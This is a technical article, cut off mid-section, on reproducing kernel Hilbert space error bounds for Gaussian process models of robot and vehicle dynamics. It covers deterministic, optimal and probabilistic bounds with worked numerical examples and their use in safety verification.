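# Reproducing kernel Hilbert space bounds on learned-model error and their use in safety verification

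## Learned dynamics, kernels and the question of safety

Engineers who control a robot or a vehicle usually work from a model, a function that gives the system's next state from its present state and the control input. When the physics is too complicated to write that function down, they fit it to recorded data. Reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) analysis bounds how far the fitted function can be from the real one, provided the real one is smooth in a precise sense. Safety verification needs such a bound because a proof about the learned model applies to the machine only if the two are close.

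Take a pendulum with a motor at its pivot. Its state x(t) at time step t consists of an angle and an angular velocity, the torque of the motor is the control input u(t), and one step later the state is

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)).

Nobody knows f exactly, since it depends on friction in the bearing and on how the motor responds. The pendulum must stay out of a certain range of angles. For a car, f would involve tyres and road surface, and the forbidden states would lie outside the lane. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) uses a form common in control engineering, in which f is a known physical model plus an unknown model error, and state and input must both stay inside given sets. The engineer then has to learn only the model error. The mathematics is the same whether the engineer learns all of f or only the error, so f can stand for whichever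 function must be learned from data.

Engineers usually check a learned model by its average error on data held back from the fitting. Suppose an engineer tests the pendulum model at 1,000 states, and the predicted velocity is wrong by 0.001 radians per second at 999 of them and by 1 radian per second at the last. The average error is only 0.002 radians per second, but a single step from that last state may end in the forbidden range. A planner may lead the system to that state even if the test data rarely include it. The planner searches for trajectories that look good under the model, and so, as *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) puts it, it "can and will exploit errors" in the learned dynamics.

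A guarantee therefore needs an error bound epsilon(x) at every state the system might reach, including states without measurements. Data alone cannot supply this bound, because a function can match every measurement and take any value in between, so some further assumption is needed. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) uses a Lipschitz constant, which caps how fast the model error can change from place to place. Its bound is the largest error on the training data plus that constant times the largest distance from any state to its nearest data point. *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning* (2022) estimates the maximum error with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, and obtains a guarantee that holds up to a statistical confidence. The RKHS approach restricts the shape of f as a whole, and its bounds are narrow near the data and widen away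 from it.

### Kernels and the RKHS norm

From here on, x stands for the complete input of f, state and control together. A kernel k(x, x') gives the strength of the tie between the value of f at x and its value at x'. The most common choice in control is the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x') = s² exp(−‖x − x'‖² / (2ℓ²)),

with an amplitude s and a length scale ℓ. Its value is s² when the inputs coincide and almost zero when they lie several length scales apart. Any kernel has to be symmetric and positive definite: for all inputs z₁, ..., zₘ and all coefficients c₁, ..., cₘ, the double sum Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ cⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ) must not be negative. The requirement matters because this sum will serve as a squared length.

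With its second argument fixed at z, the squared exponential kernel is a bump centred at z, written k(·, z). Weighted sums of bumps give more complicated functions, and for such a sum, f = Σᵢ cᵢ k(·, zᵢ), the RKHS norm has a closed form:

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ cⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ).

The inner product of two such sums (the analogue of the dot product of two vectors) has the same form, with one function's coefficients replacing cᵢ and the other's replacing cⱼ. The RKHS consists of all such finite sums and their limits, and each positive definite kernel has exactly one RKHS. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) gives the full construction.

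The space owes its name to the reproducing property,

f(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩,

which turns the evaluation of a function into an inner product with the kernel. For a finite sum it is easy to check: the inner product of Σᵢ cᵢ k(·, zᵢ) with k(·, x) is Σᵢ cᵢ k(zᵢ, x), which is f(x). An inner product never exceeds the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), and two consequences follow at once:

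|f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ √k(x, x),

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ ‖f‖ √(k(x, x) + k(x', x') − 2k(x, x')).

So a single number, the norm, caps both the size of f and how quickly it can change, at every input.

A function needs a large norm to change sharply over a short distance. Let s = 1 and take two inputs a tenth of a length scale apart. The kernel value between them is 0.995, and the square root in the second inequality is about 0.1, so a function that falls from +1 to −1 between them must have a norm of at least 20. If the same fall takes two length scales, a norm of about 1.5 is enough. The steeper function can be built by taking 200.5 times the bump at the first input and subtracting 200.5 times the bump at the second. The two bumps nearly cancel, leaving a steep slope between the inputs.

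The same effect appears in the frequency domain. For the squared exponential kernel, Kanagawa and colleagues give the squared norm as an integral over the function's frequency components, in which the squared magnitude at angular frequency ω has a weight proportional to exp(ℓ²ω²/2). Relative to frequency zero, the weight is 1.6 at ω = 1/ℓ, 90 at 3/ℓ and about 270,000 at 5/ℓ. Ripples much finer than the length scale therefore add far more to the norm than slow variations of the same amplitude. A function with a kink has no finite norm, since every function in this space is infinitely differentiable. In machines, dry friction, whose force flips sign when the motion reverses, can put a kink into f, and then no value of B is large enough. Matérn kernels, a family with adjustable smoothness, are less restrictive because their spaces require only a finite number of derivatives.

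### Gaussian process regression

The data are n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) with yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + vᵢ, where the noise vᵢ may come from a sensor or from a disturbance acting on the system. Let y be the vector of observations, K the n-by-n matrix of kernel values between data points, kₙ(x) the vector of kernel values between x and the data points, and I the identity matrix. Gaussian process regression returns a prediction and a posterior standard deviation:

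mu(x) = kₙ(x)ᵀ (K + lambda I)⁻¹ y,

sigma²(x) = k(x, x) − kₙ(x)ᵀ (K + lambda I)⁻¹ kₙ(x).

The name comes from a probabilistic interpretation. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, here with mean zero and covariances given by k. If f were such a function and the noise were normal with variance lambda, then mu(x) and sigma(x) would be the mean and standard deviation of f(x) given the data.

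The prediction does not depend on that reading. The same mu is the kernel ridge regression estimate, the function g in the RKHS that minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − g(xᵢ))² + lambda ‖g‖².

The argument is short. Split any candidate g into a weighted sum of bumps at the data points and a remainder orthogonal to all of them. By the reproducing property the remainder is zero at every data point, so it adds to the norm without improving the fit, and the minimiser has no use for it. What is left is a problem in n coefficients, and its solution is (K + lambda I)⁻¹ y. (Kanagawa and colleagues average the squared errors instead of summing them, so their regularisation constant equals lambda/n.)

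The formula for sigma(x) does not contain the measured results y, so with the kernel and lambda fixed, it depends only on where the engineer measured. A gentle system and a violent one measured at the same inputs have identical values of sigma(x). *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) accordingly treats sigma(x) as a measure of uncertainty due to lack of data. The error bound must therefore use something other than sigma(x) to account for how wildly f might vary.

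### The standard assumption

Almost all of this literature assumes that f lies in the RKHS of a known kernel and that its norm is at most a known number B. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024), in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, state this assumption for a compact set of inputs and stress that they do not take f to be a sample from a Gaussian process. Their noise is not normal either. The formulas for mu and sigma remain useful, even though the probabilistic assumptions behind them do not hold here.

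The norm bound B is meaningful only relative to a particular kernel. Multiplying the kernel by four halves every norm, and shortening the length scale reduces the norm of a steep function. Engineers often choose the amplitude and length scales that make the data most probable under the Gaussian process model, then hold them fixed while computing bounds, as in *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026). The theorems do not directly cover this practice because they assume a correct kernel given in advance, as Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) point out in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently derive B from ordinary engineering knowledge.

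### A fixed function and a random one

The Bayesian view gives an error estimate from sigma(x) without needing B. It treats f as a random draw from the Gaussian process, so f(x) lies within 1.96 sigma(x) of mu(x) with probability 95%. But that probability is an average over all the functions the process could have produced, whereas the pendulum being tested has one fixed f, and only the noise changes when the engineer repeats the experiment. A frequentist probability is how often a bound computed from fresh data would hold for that particular f. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe argue that robust control needs frequentist bounds, because it builds a set of models that contains the true system with a given probability and then finds a controller that works for all of them.

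Suppose s = ℓ = 1 and the engineer has a single noise-free measurement of the steep function above, y = 1 at input 0. At input 0.1, the formulas (with lambda = 0) give mu = 0.995 and sigma = 0.0998, so the Bayesian 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 1.19. The true value is −1, so the error is 20 times sigma, and repeating the measurement will not reduce it. The Bayesian statement is still correct about draws from the Gaussian process, because they hardly ever look like this function, but that does not help the owner of this system.

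Knowing the norm of f makes it possible to bound the error. Kanagawa and colleagues show that for noise-free data, sigma(x) is exactly the worst error at x over all functions of norm at most 1, so if f has norm at most B, its error is at most B sigma(x). Here the norm is 20.02 and the bound is 1.998, just above the actual error of 1.995. Noise makes the multiplier more complicated, but the common bounds keep the form beta sigma(x), where the scaling factor beta depends on B, among other things. Control engineers have often set beta to a constant picked by hand. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe note that this may work in practice but invalidates every guarantee based on these bounds.

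More data do not necessarily make sigma a reliable measure of error. Hadji and Szábo (2019), in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, studied a close relative of the squared exponential kernel, with its length scale tuned to the data, in an idealised continuous version of regression. For a large class of fixed functions, the probability that the Bayesian 95% region contains the truth tends to zero as data accumulate. Widening the region by any factor that grows more slowly than √(log n) does not prevent this. These functions have only finite smoothness, which puts them outside the kernel's RKHS. For much smoother, analytic functions, a constant widening factor brings the coverage to one. The theorem therefore shows the risk of using a very smooth kernel to model a rougher function, an easy mistake to make with the default kernel.

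The Bayesian and RKHS views share formulas but make different assumptions about the unknown function. When a kernel's RKHS is infinite-dimensional, as it is for the squared exponential and Matérn kernels, a draw from the corresponding Gaussian process is, with probability one, slightly too rough to lie in that space. A Bayesian who took the prior literally would therefore give probability zero to the standard assumption that the unknown function lies in the RKHS. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), a survey, treats this as a drawback of RKHS bounds, which become less effective as the kernel gets smoother and its RKHS shrinks relative to the set of functions the prior can produce. It still recommends non-Bayesian bounds when the aim is a robust safety guarantee.

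### Deterministic, pointwise and uniform bounds

If the noise has a hard limit, a bound can hold without exception:

|f(x) − mu(x)| ≤ epsilon(x) for every x.

This is a deterministic bound. If the noise is merely sub-Gaussian, meaning random with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, an unlucky data set can mislead any method, and the bound comes with a failure probability delta. There are two ways to attach it. A pointwise bound reads

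for every x: P( |f(x) − mu(x)| ≤ epsilon(x) ) ≥ 1 − delta,

and a uniform bound reads

P( |f(x) − mu(x)| ≤ epsilon(x) for every x ) ≥ 1 − delta.

In both formulas, the probability is over the noise in the data. They differ only in where "for every x" appears, but this greatly changes the guarantee. A pointwise bound allows every data set to violate it somewhere, provided that no single state has a violation probability above delta. Take delta = 0.05 and a trajectory through 100 states. If the bound failed independently at each state with probability 0.05, it would hold along the whole trajectory with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Failures at neighbouring states tend to coincide, so the actual probability is higher, but a pointwise bound gives no way to calculate how much higher.

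Feedback makes the problem worse because the controller uses mu to choose where the system goes, and mu depends on the noise in the data, so the states the system visits depend on that noise too. An error bound that holds with a given probability at a state chosen in advance need not hold with the same probability at a state chosen this way. A uniform bound covers these states, and *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* requires one for safe predictive control. If the system keeps learning while it runs, the bound must also hold after every update. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) therefore use a bound that holds, with a given probability, for every x and every number of data points simultaneously.

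Reed and colleagues call one of their corollaries a uniform bound, but it is still pointwise because "for every x" stays outside the probability. The corollary only replaces epsilon(x) with its largest value over a region.

### Confidence and safety probability

Random disturbances during operation introduce a second probability. Suppose gusts of wind push the pendulum. From one afternoon's data, the engineer computes a uniform error bound with delta = 0.05, so the confidence, meaning the probability over the data that the bound is right, is 95%. The engineer then proves that any system within the bound stays out of the forbidden angles for T = 100 steps with probability at least 0.99. This safety probability is taken over future gusts.

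If the future gusts are independent of the data, the two probabilities multiply to at least 94%, but this figure does not show which failures would be linked. Suppose 1,000 identical pendulums run on the model from that one afternoon. Gusts should cause at most about ten to fail if the error bound is right, but if it is wrong, the guarantee lapses for all 1,000 together, and running them again tomorrow on the same model won't restore it. A wider error bound or more data can raise confidence in the bound, whereas even perfect knowledge of f would not remove the gusts.

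### States with several components

Gaussian process regression predicts one number, but the pendulum's next state has two components, so the usual approach is to fit a separate model to each. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) gives each component fᵢ its own kernel, known norm bound Bᵢ, mu and sigma, and *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) makes the same assumption. A probabilistic guarantee on the whole state requires dividing the failure probability delta among the components, a step that deterministic bounds don't need. If each of the m bounds has a failure probability of delta/m, the chance that at least one fails is at most delta, whether or not the failures are independent. For m = 4 and delta = 0.05, each component gets 0.0125. This loosens the usual bounds only modestly, because they depend on delta through log(1/delta),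 which rises here from 3.0 to 4.4.

Together, the component bounds confine the error to a box with half-widths epsilonᵢ(x). The box does not account for relations between the components, although in a mechanical system one unknown force often disturbs several of them at once. Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, treat f as a single function with several outputs and derive a tight deterministic bound for it. They illustrate the bound with an example inspired by the dynamics of a quadrotor drone.

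## Error bounds when measurement noise has a known limit

The deterministic bounds assume that the noise in every measurement satisfies |vᵢ| ≤ w, where w is a known limit. Reed and colleagues consider such a limit realistic for many machines, because engineers filter out outliers and no physical system travels an infinite distance in one time step. Within this limit, the noise may follow any distribution and may even be the same in every measurement. When w = 0, the bound has a short proof, and the versions for noisy data build on it.

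### Exact measurements

Suppose yᵢ = f(xᵢ) exactly, at n different inputs, and the kernel matrix K has an inverse. Setting lambda to zero in the formula for mu(x) gives the interpolant

s(x) = kₙ(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y,

a weighted sum of bumps at the data points that passes through every measurement.

To compare s with f, split f as in the argument for kernel ridge regression, into a weighted sum of these bumps and an orthogonal remainder. The remainder is zero at every data point, so the weighted sum agrees with f there. Only one weighted sum of the n bumps does so, and that is s. The interpolant is therefore the orthogonal projection of f onto the space spanned by the bumps, and the remainder is f − s. Pythagoras' theorem gives

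‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖f − s‖², and so ‖f − s‖² ≤ B² − ‖s‖².

The engineer can compute the right-hand side, because ‖s‖² = yᵀK⁻¹y.

Now take a new input x. The reproducing property turns the error there into an inner product, f(x) − s(x) = ⟨f − s, k(·, x)⟩. Split the bump k(·, x) in the same way as f. The part that lies in the span of the data bumps contributes nothing, since f − s is orthogonal to it. The other part has length

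P(x) = √(k(x, x) − kₙ(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ kₙ(x)),

which approximation theorists call the power function. It equals sigma(x) with lambda = 0. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives the bound:

|f(x) − s(x)| ≤ P(x) √(B² − ‖s‖²).

Dropping ‖s‖² gives the simpler noise-free bound B sigma(x) used earlier for the steep function. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) give both forms in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*. The sharper form cannot be improved without further assumptions, because some function with norm B fits every measurement and differs from s at x by exactly the bound. This function is s plus the part of k(·, x) orthogonal to the kernel bumps at the data points, scaled until the total norm is B.

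Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones (2020), in *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise*, prove the bound a second way, which explains what the norm does. Treat the unknown value f(x) as one more measurement and interpolate again. The squared norm of the new interpolant is

‖s‖² + (f(x) − s(x))² / P(x)²,

and it cannot exceed B². A new measurement thus raises the norm only if it differs from the prediction, and it raises it most where P(x) is small, that is, close to existing data. The same identity shows that a further exact measurement never widens the interval for f at any input.

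### One exact observation

Let k(x, x') = exp(−(x − x')²/2) and B = 1, and suppose the engineer has measured f(0) = 0.8 without error. At x = 1 the kernel value is exp(−1/2) = 0.607. The prediction is 0.607 × 0.8 = 0.485, and the power function is √(1 − 0.607²) = 0.795. With a single measurement and k(0, 0) = 1, the squared norm of the interpolant is 0.8² = 0.64. The bound is therefore

0.795 × √(1 − 0.64) = 0.795 × 0.6 = 0.477,

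which puts f(1) between 0.008 and 0.962.

The bound depends on the measured value as well as its location. A reading of f(0) = 0 would have given a bound of 0.795 at the same input, because a zero reading uses up none of B². The reading of 0.8 uses up 64% of B², which reduces the bound even far from the measurement. At x = 3, the prediction is almost zero and the bound is 0.600, compared with 1 without any data. A reading of 1.1 would make the expression under the root negative, so the engineer would know that B = 1 is wrong for this function.

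### Adding noise

With noise, the engineer no longer knows the true values at the data points and usually smooths the data with a positive lambda. The prediction is still a weighted sum of the readings,

mu(x) = a(x)ᵀ y, with a(x) = (K + lambda I)⁻¹ kₙ(x).

Write fₙ for the vector of true values at the data points and v for the noise vector, so that y = fₙ + v. Reed and colleagues split the error into two parts:

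|f(x) − mu(x)| ≤ |f(x) − a(x)ᵀ fₙ| + |a(x)ᵀ v|.

One part is the error the same weights would make on exact data, and the other is how far noise can shift the prediction.

For the error on exact data, they repeat the Cauchy–Schwarz argument with a modified inner product,

{g, h} = ⟨g, h⟩ − gₙᵀ (K + lambda I)⁻¹ hₙ,

where gₙ and hₙ hold the values of g and h at the data points. This is a legitimate replacement because the subtracted term never makes a squared length negative. Under the new product, f and k(·, x) have inner product f(x) − a(x)ᵀ fₙ, which is exactly the error in question. The squared length of k(·, x) becomes sigma²(x), and that of f is at most B² − fₙᵀ (K + lambda I)⁻¹ fₙ. The true values fₙ are unknown but lie within w of the readings, so the engineer takes the worst case,

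c = the minimum of (y − u)ᵀ (K + lambda I)⁻¹ (y − u) over all vectors u with |uᵢ| ≤ w.

This is a convex quadratic program, and the engineer has to solve it only once per data set. The noise can shift the prediction furthest if every vᵢ has size w and the sign of its weight. Together these steps give the deterministic theorem:

|f(x) − mu(x)| ≤ sigma(x) √(B² − c) + w Σᵢ |aᵢ(x)|.

The bound holds for every positive lambda, even if lambda is unrelated to the real noise. A small lambda reduces sigma(x) but tends to increase the weights, so an intermediate value gives the narrowest bound. On 20 noisy samples of x sin(x), Reed and colleagues obtained the narrowest bounds with √lambda between a tenth and a fifth of w.

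Return to the single observation, now with y = 0.8, w = 0.1 and lambda = 0.01. The prediction at x = 1 falls slightly to 0.480, and sigma(1) is 0.797. The true value at 0 could be as low as 0.7, so c = 0.7²/1.01 = 0.485, and the bound is

0.797 × √(1 − 0.485) + 0.1 × 0.601 = 0.572 + 0.060 = 0.632.

Noise causes nearly all of the increase from 0.477. A reading that is off by 0.1 can shift the prediction by 0.060. Noise adds another 0.091 because the true value at 0 might be only 0.7. The data would then account for 49% of B² instead of 64%, so f could vary more elsewhere. The smoothing parameter lambda adds the remaining 0.004.

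### Other closed-form bounds

Hashimoto, Saoud and colleagues (2020), in *Learning-based Symbolic Abstractions for Nonlinear Control Systems*, use a bound with a single term. It requires lambda = w²:

|f(x) − mu(x)| ≤ sigma(x) √(B² + n − yᵀ (K + w² I)⁻¹ y).

The term n is the largest possible value of Σᵢ vᵢ²/lambda, since each reading can contribute at most w²/w² = 1. Earlier safe-control methods relied on bounds containing the information gain, which measures how much n observations can reveal about f and is hard to compute exactly. This bound requires only B, w and the data. In the one-point example, however, it is 0.932, nearly as wide as the bound of 1 that holds without any data.

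Maddalena and colleagues make the interpolant of the noisy readings, s̃(x) = kₙ(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y, an intermediate step between f and the smoothed prediction. With c₀ for the value of c at lambda = 0, their theorem says that

|f(x) − mu(x)| ≤ P(x) √(B² − c₀) + w Σᵢ |[K⁻¹ kₙ(x)]ᵢ| + |s̃(x) − mu(x)|.

The last term is the error added by smoothing. In the example it is 0.005, and the total is 0.633. Maddalena and colleagues also treat a different estimate, the function of smallest norm that stays within w of every reading, which does not need lambda. On a one-dimensional test function, going from 20 to 100 samples reduced the average width of the region around the prediction from 2.14 to 1.41 for Hashimoto's bound. The width fell from 1.20 to 0.73 for one of their own bounds and from 1.35 to 0.74 for the other.

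More readings can widen the bound of Maddalena and colleagues at some inputs. If two data points lie very close together, K is nearly singular and K⁻¹kₙ(x) can contain large weights of opposite sign, which amplify any difference in the noise of the two readings. In a two-dimensional test with 625 readings and noise up to 0.5, the average bound was 2.10 when the inputs formed a grid and 3.60 when they were random. Adding 44 readings on the boundary of the random set reduced the average for random inputs to 2.66. An engineer can also avoid the widening without more data by keeping the intersection of the intervals computed before and after a reading is added, since both contain f(x) with certainty.

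Reed and colleagues' bound uses the inverse of K + lambda I instead of K⁻¹. That inverse always exists, so the theorem also covers kernels for which K is singular, including those that pass the inputs through a neural network first. The bound is also usually tighter than Hashimoto's, though in their tests Hashimoto's was tighter for a five-dimensional car model when lambda was very small.

### The tightest interval

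All these bounds are symmetric around a chosen prediction, and those that split the error use the worst case for each part separately. In the example, Reed's bound gives an interval from −0.152 to 1.113 for f(1), but f(1) cannot exceed 1 because |f(x)| ≤ B √k(x, x) = 1. The upper end results from contradictory assumptions about the reading at 0. The noise term puts f(1) furthest above the prediction if the reading was 0.1 too low, so that f(0) = 0.9, but the value of c is based on the reading being 0.1 too high, so that f(0) = 0.7.

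Scharnhorst, Maddalena and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, remove this slack by asking directly for the largest f(x) consistent with what the engineer knows:

maximise f(x) over all f with ‖f‖ ≤ B and |f(xᵢ) − yᵢ| ≤ w for every i.

The search is over an infinite-dimensional space, but the same projection argument reduces the unknowns to n + 1 numbers, the function's values at the n data points and at x. If z is the vector of these values and K₊ is the kernel matrix of the same inputs, the norm constraint becomes zᵀ K₊⁻¹ z ≤ B². One convex program then finds the largest f(x), and a second finds the smallest. No method that uses only B, w and the data can give a narrower interval.

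With one observation, the solution is easy to find by hand. For a given value of f(0), the noise-free bound limits f(1) to 0.607 f(0) ± 0.795 √(1 − f(0)²). As f(0) ranges from 0.7 to 0.9, f(1) has both its highest value, 0.992, and its lowest, −0.143, at f(0) = 0.7. Reed's lower end was already close to −0.143 because its two assumptions agree there.

| Bound at x = 1 | Interval for f(1) | Width |
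|---|---|---|
| No data, B = 1 | −1 to 1 | 2.00 |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | −0.452 to 1.412 | 1.86 |
| Maddalena and colleagues | −0.153 to 1.114 | 1.27 |
| Reed and colleagues, deterministic | −0.152 to 1.113 | 1.26 |
| Scharnhorst and colleagues | −0.143 to 0.992 | 1.14 |
| Exact reading, w = 0 | 0.008 to 0.962 | 0.95 |

Extra data can never widen the optimal interval, because each reading only adds a constraint. Repeated readings at one input can determine f exactly there. If one reading is too high by the noise limit w and another is too low by w, only their midpoint fits both.

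The main drawback is computation, because the engineer must solve two optimisation problems for every input of interest. Stopping the maximisation early would also give an upper bound that is too small to be safe. Scharnhorst and colleagues therefore also derive the dual problem, a minimisation in which every feasible point gives a valid upper bound. The dual also avoids inverting the kernel matrix.

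A tighter bound can determine whether verification succeeds. Scharnhorst and colleagues simulated a chemical reactor in which two concentrations had to stay within set ranges. A controller planned the inputs from a learned model without any error bound, and they then computed a box around the possible concentrations at each step. The boxes had an average area of 0.178 with a closed-form bound and 0.074 with the optimal one. One of the closed-form boxes extended below the minimum concentration, so only the optimal bound certified the planned inputs. This certificate depends on a value of B that they estimated from 400 samples and then enlarged.

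### Energy-bounded noise

Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*, limit the total energy of the noise instead of each reading: Σᵢ vᵢ² ≤ E. A limit of w on each reading implies E = n w², so their result also covers the earlier setting. (They allow more general limits, in which the noise has a kernel and a norm bound of its own.) The task is again to find the largest possible f(x), now subject to

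f(xᵢ) + vᵢ = yᵢ for every i, ‖f‖² ≤ B², and Σᵢ vᵢ² ≤ E.

Two separate quadratic limits make the problem awkward, so they first merge them into one. For any lambda > 0, every pair of f and v that respects both limits also satisfies

‖f‖² + Σᵢ vᵢ²/lambda ≤ B² + E/lambda.

The merged condition admits some additional pairs, so the maximum under it can only be larger, which makes it a valid upper bound. It also has a closed form, for the same reason as in the noise-free case. Treat f and v together as a single vector whose squared length is the left-hand side. The readings are exact measurements of this vector, and projecting it onto what they determine leads to the familiar formulas:

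f(x) ≤ mu(x) + beta sigma(x), with beta² = B² + E/lambda − yᵀ (K + lambda I)⁻¹ y.

Here B² + E/lambda replaces B², and yᵀ (K + lambda I)⁻¹ y is the smallest squared length consistent with the readings. Changing the plus sign before beta to a minus gives a lower bound on f(x).

By the main theorem, the smallest of these upper bounds over all positive lambda equals the true maximum, so merging the limits does not loosen the bound when lambda is chosen optimally. The proof uses Lagrange multipliers, which measure how much the maximum would rise if a limit were loosened slightly. The best lambda is the multiplier of the norm limit divided by that of the energy limit. If the energy limit is so loose that the readings do not constrain f(x) from above, the best lambda is infinite and the bound returns to B √k(x, x). At a measured input, the energy limit may be the only one that matters, in which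 case the best lambda tends to zero and the upper bound is the reading plus √E.

The optimisation over functions is now a search over one positive number, lambda, repeated for each input and each end of the interval. In the one-point example E = 0.01, and the upper bound for f(1) is 1.412 at lambda = 0.01, 1.028 at lambda = 0.1 and 0.992 at the best lambda, about 0.65. The best lambda for the lower bound is about 0.08, which gives −0.143. Both ends match the optimal interval in the table, because for a single reading the energy limit and the limit w are the same condition. If w were 0.2, the upper bound would be 1, and the reading would give no information about how large f(1) can be.

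Each trial value of lambda requires one ordinary Gaussian process computation, and the search can stop at any point because every value gives a valid bound. However, the method limits only the sum of the squared errors, which constrains each reading less as the number of readings grows. With n = 100, the condition Σᵢ vᵢ² ≤ 100 w² allows a single reading to be off by 10w if all the others are exact. If the engineer knows that no reading is off by more than w, the program of Scharnhorst and colleagues gives a tighter interval.

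### Several outputs and other noise limits

In their 2026 paper on functions with several outputs, Lahr and colleagues remove this trade-off by allowing any number of quadratic limits on the noise, vᵀPⱼv < Eⱼ, and giving each its own parameter lambdaⱼ. A single limit on Σᵢ vᵢ² leads back to the energy result. One limit per reading leads to the optimal interval of Scharnhorst and colleagues, now as a search over n positive numbers without further constraints. For a function with one output the scaling factor becomes

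beta² = B² + Σⱼ Eⱼ/lambdaⱼ − yᵀ (K + N)⁻¹ y,

where N is the inverse of Σⱼ Pⱼ/lambdaⱼ. Every choice of positive parameters gives a valid bound, and any point where the gradient vanishes is a global minimum, so ordinary gradient descent cannot get stuck at a merely local one. Setting every lambdaⱼ to w² reproduces Hashimoto's bound, which is loose because it never adjusts these parameters.

For a function with several outputs, each measurement may be any linear combination of them. The optimal bound applies to one chosen direction at a time, such as horizontal acceleration. With fixed parameters, a single ellipsoid also contains the error of all outputs together.

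Their drone example shows how much a precise noise description can tighten the bound. They learned a two-dimensional quadrotor's unexplained acceleration as a function of its tilt angle, using measurements disturbed by wind of up to 4.0 units horizontally but only 0.5 vertically. They scored each method from 0 for the optimal bound to 1 for the bound without data. With 100 measurements, Scharnhorst's method scored 0.22 on average, because it had to replace the elliptical wind limit with a limit of 4.0 in every direction. Reed's closed-form bound scored 0.70 on average and 2.09 at worst, where it was looser than the bound without data. Gradient descent on the new bound came within 0.005 of the optimum on average, in about 1.5 seconds.

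With 1,000 measurements, a general-purpose solver needed about 300 seconds to find the optimal bound. Gradient descent, stopped after 100 steps, took five seconds but reached only 0.15. More than 95% of the best parameters were infinite, so the corresponding readings had no influence on the bound at that input, and 100 steps were too few to approach those values. Scharnhorst's method reached 0.19 in under three seconds, so the more precise noise description helped little at this size.

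### Worst-case noise does not average out

Lahr and colleagues (2025) also compare deterministic and probabilistic bounds as data accumulate. They generated random functions of norm 1 on the interval from 0 to 4 and set B = 1. The noise was independent with mean zero, drawn from a normal distribution truncated to ±0.01. They varied n from 1 to 1,000, set E = n × 0.01² and averaged the results over 1,000 functions. The probabilistic bound was a standard one for sub-Gaussian noise, with 99% confidence. With few data points, the deterministic bounds were much tighter. Beyond a certain n they hardly improved, while the probabilistic bound continued to shrink and eventually became tighter.

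A worst-case analysis must allow for the noise being the same everywhere. If all readings in a small region could be 0.01 too high, a function lying 0.01 below them is consistent with the data, and a thousand more readings with the same error won't rule it out. Averaging does reduce noise that is independent with mean zero. If each reading has a standard deviation of 0.01, the average of 100 has a standard deviation of 0.001. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) finds deterministic bounds overly conservative and uses knowledge of the noise distribution to tighten them.

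A probabilistic bound can fail if its assumptions about the noise are wrong. Suppose the pendulum's velocity sensor has a constant offset of 0.005, within its rated limit of 0.01. A probabilistic bound that assumes zero-mean noise converges to f + 0.005 as readings accumulate and eventually excludes the true f, even though its stated confidence is still 99%. The deterministic bound stays wide enough to contain f. Correlated noise, which is common in data recorded along a trajectory, causes a similar problem. A gust that lasts for 50 time steps disturbs 50 successive readings in the same direction, so they carry much less information than 50 independent readings, and a bound that treats them as independent shrinks too fast.

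Deterministic bounds also let the engineer choose which data to use. Lahr and colleagues point out that the probabilistic bounds can handle only data sets that grow, which rules out the common shortcut of computing with a subset of the data. A deterministic bound holds for every subset, including one selected after looking at the measurements.

These bounds are guaranteed only if the noise never exceeds w in magnitude. Scharnhorst and colleagues warn that a new reading can be inconsistent with a value of w estimated from past data, in which case no function satisfies all the constraints and the engineer has to raise w. A value that is too small can also go unnoticed. For example, if the true f(0) is 0.5 and the sensor's only reading is 0.8, that reading is consistent with w = 0.1 and B = 1, but the interval computed at x = 0 runs from 0.7 to 0.9 and does not contain the true value.

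## Error bounds that hold everywhere with high probability

An engineer who accepts a small failure probability delta can take advantage of random errors that average out. Most probabilistic bounds in this literature have the form

P( |f(x) − muₙ(x)| ≤ betaₙ sigmaₙ(x) for every x and every n ) ≥ 1 − delta,

where the subscript n marks quantities computed from the first n readings. This is a uniform bound that also covers every n, so the engineer can relearn after each reading without dividing delta among the updates.

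The noise must be R-sub-Gaussian given the past, which means that for every number s,

E[ exp(s vᵢ) | past ] ≤ exp(s²R²/2).

Here the past includes the current input xᵢ and all earlier inputs and readings. The condition implies that vᵢ has mean zero and variance at most R². Zero-mean noise satisfies it if the noise is normal with standard deviation R or never exceeds R in magnitude.

### Separating the noise from the input

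The proof starts from the same split as the deterministic bounds:

|f(x) − mu(x)| ≤ |f(x) − a(x)ᵀ fₙ| + |a(x)ᵀ v|.

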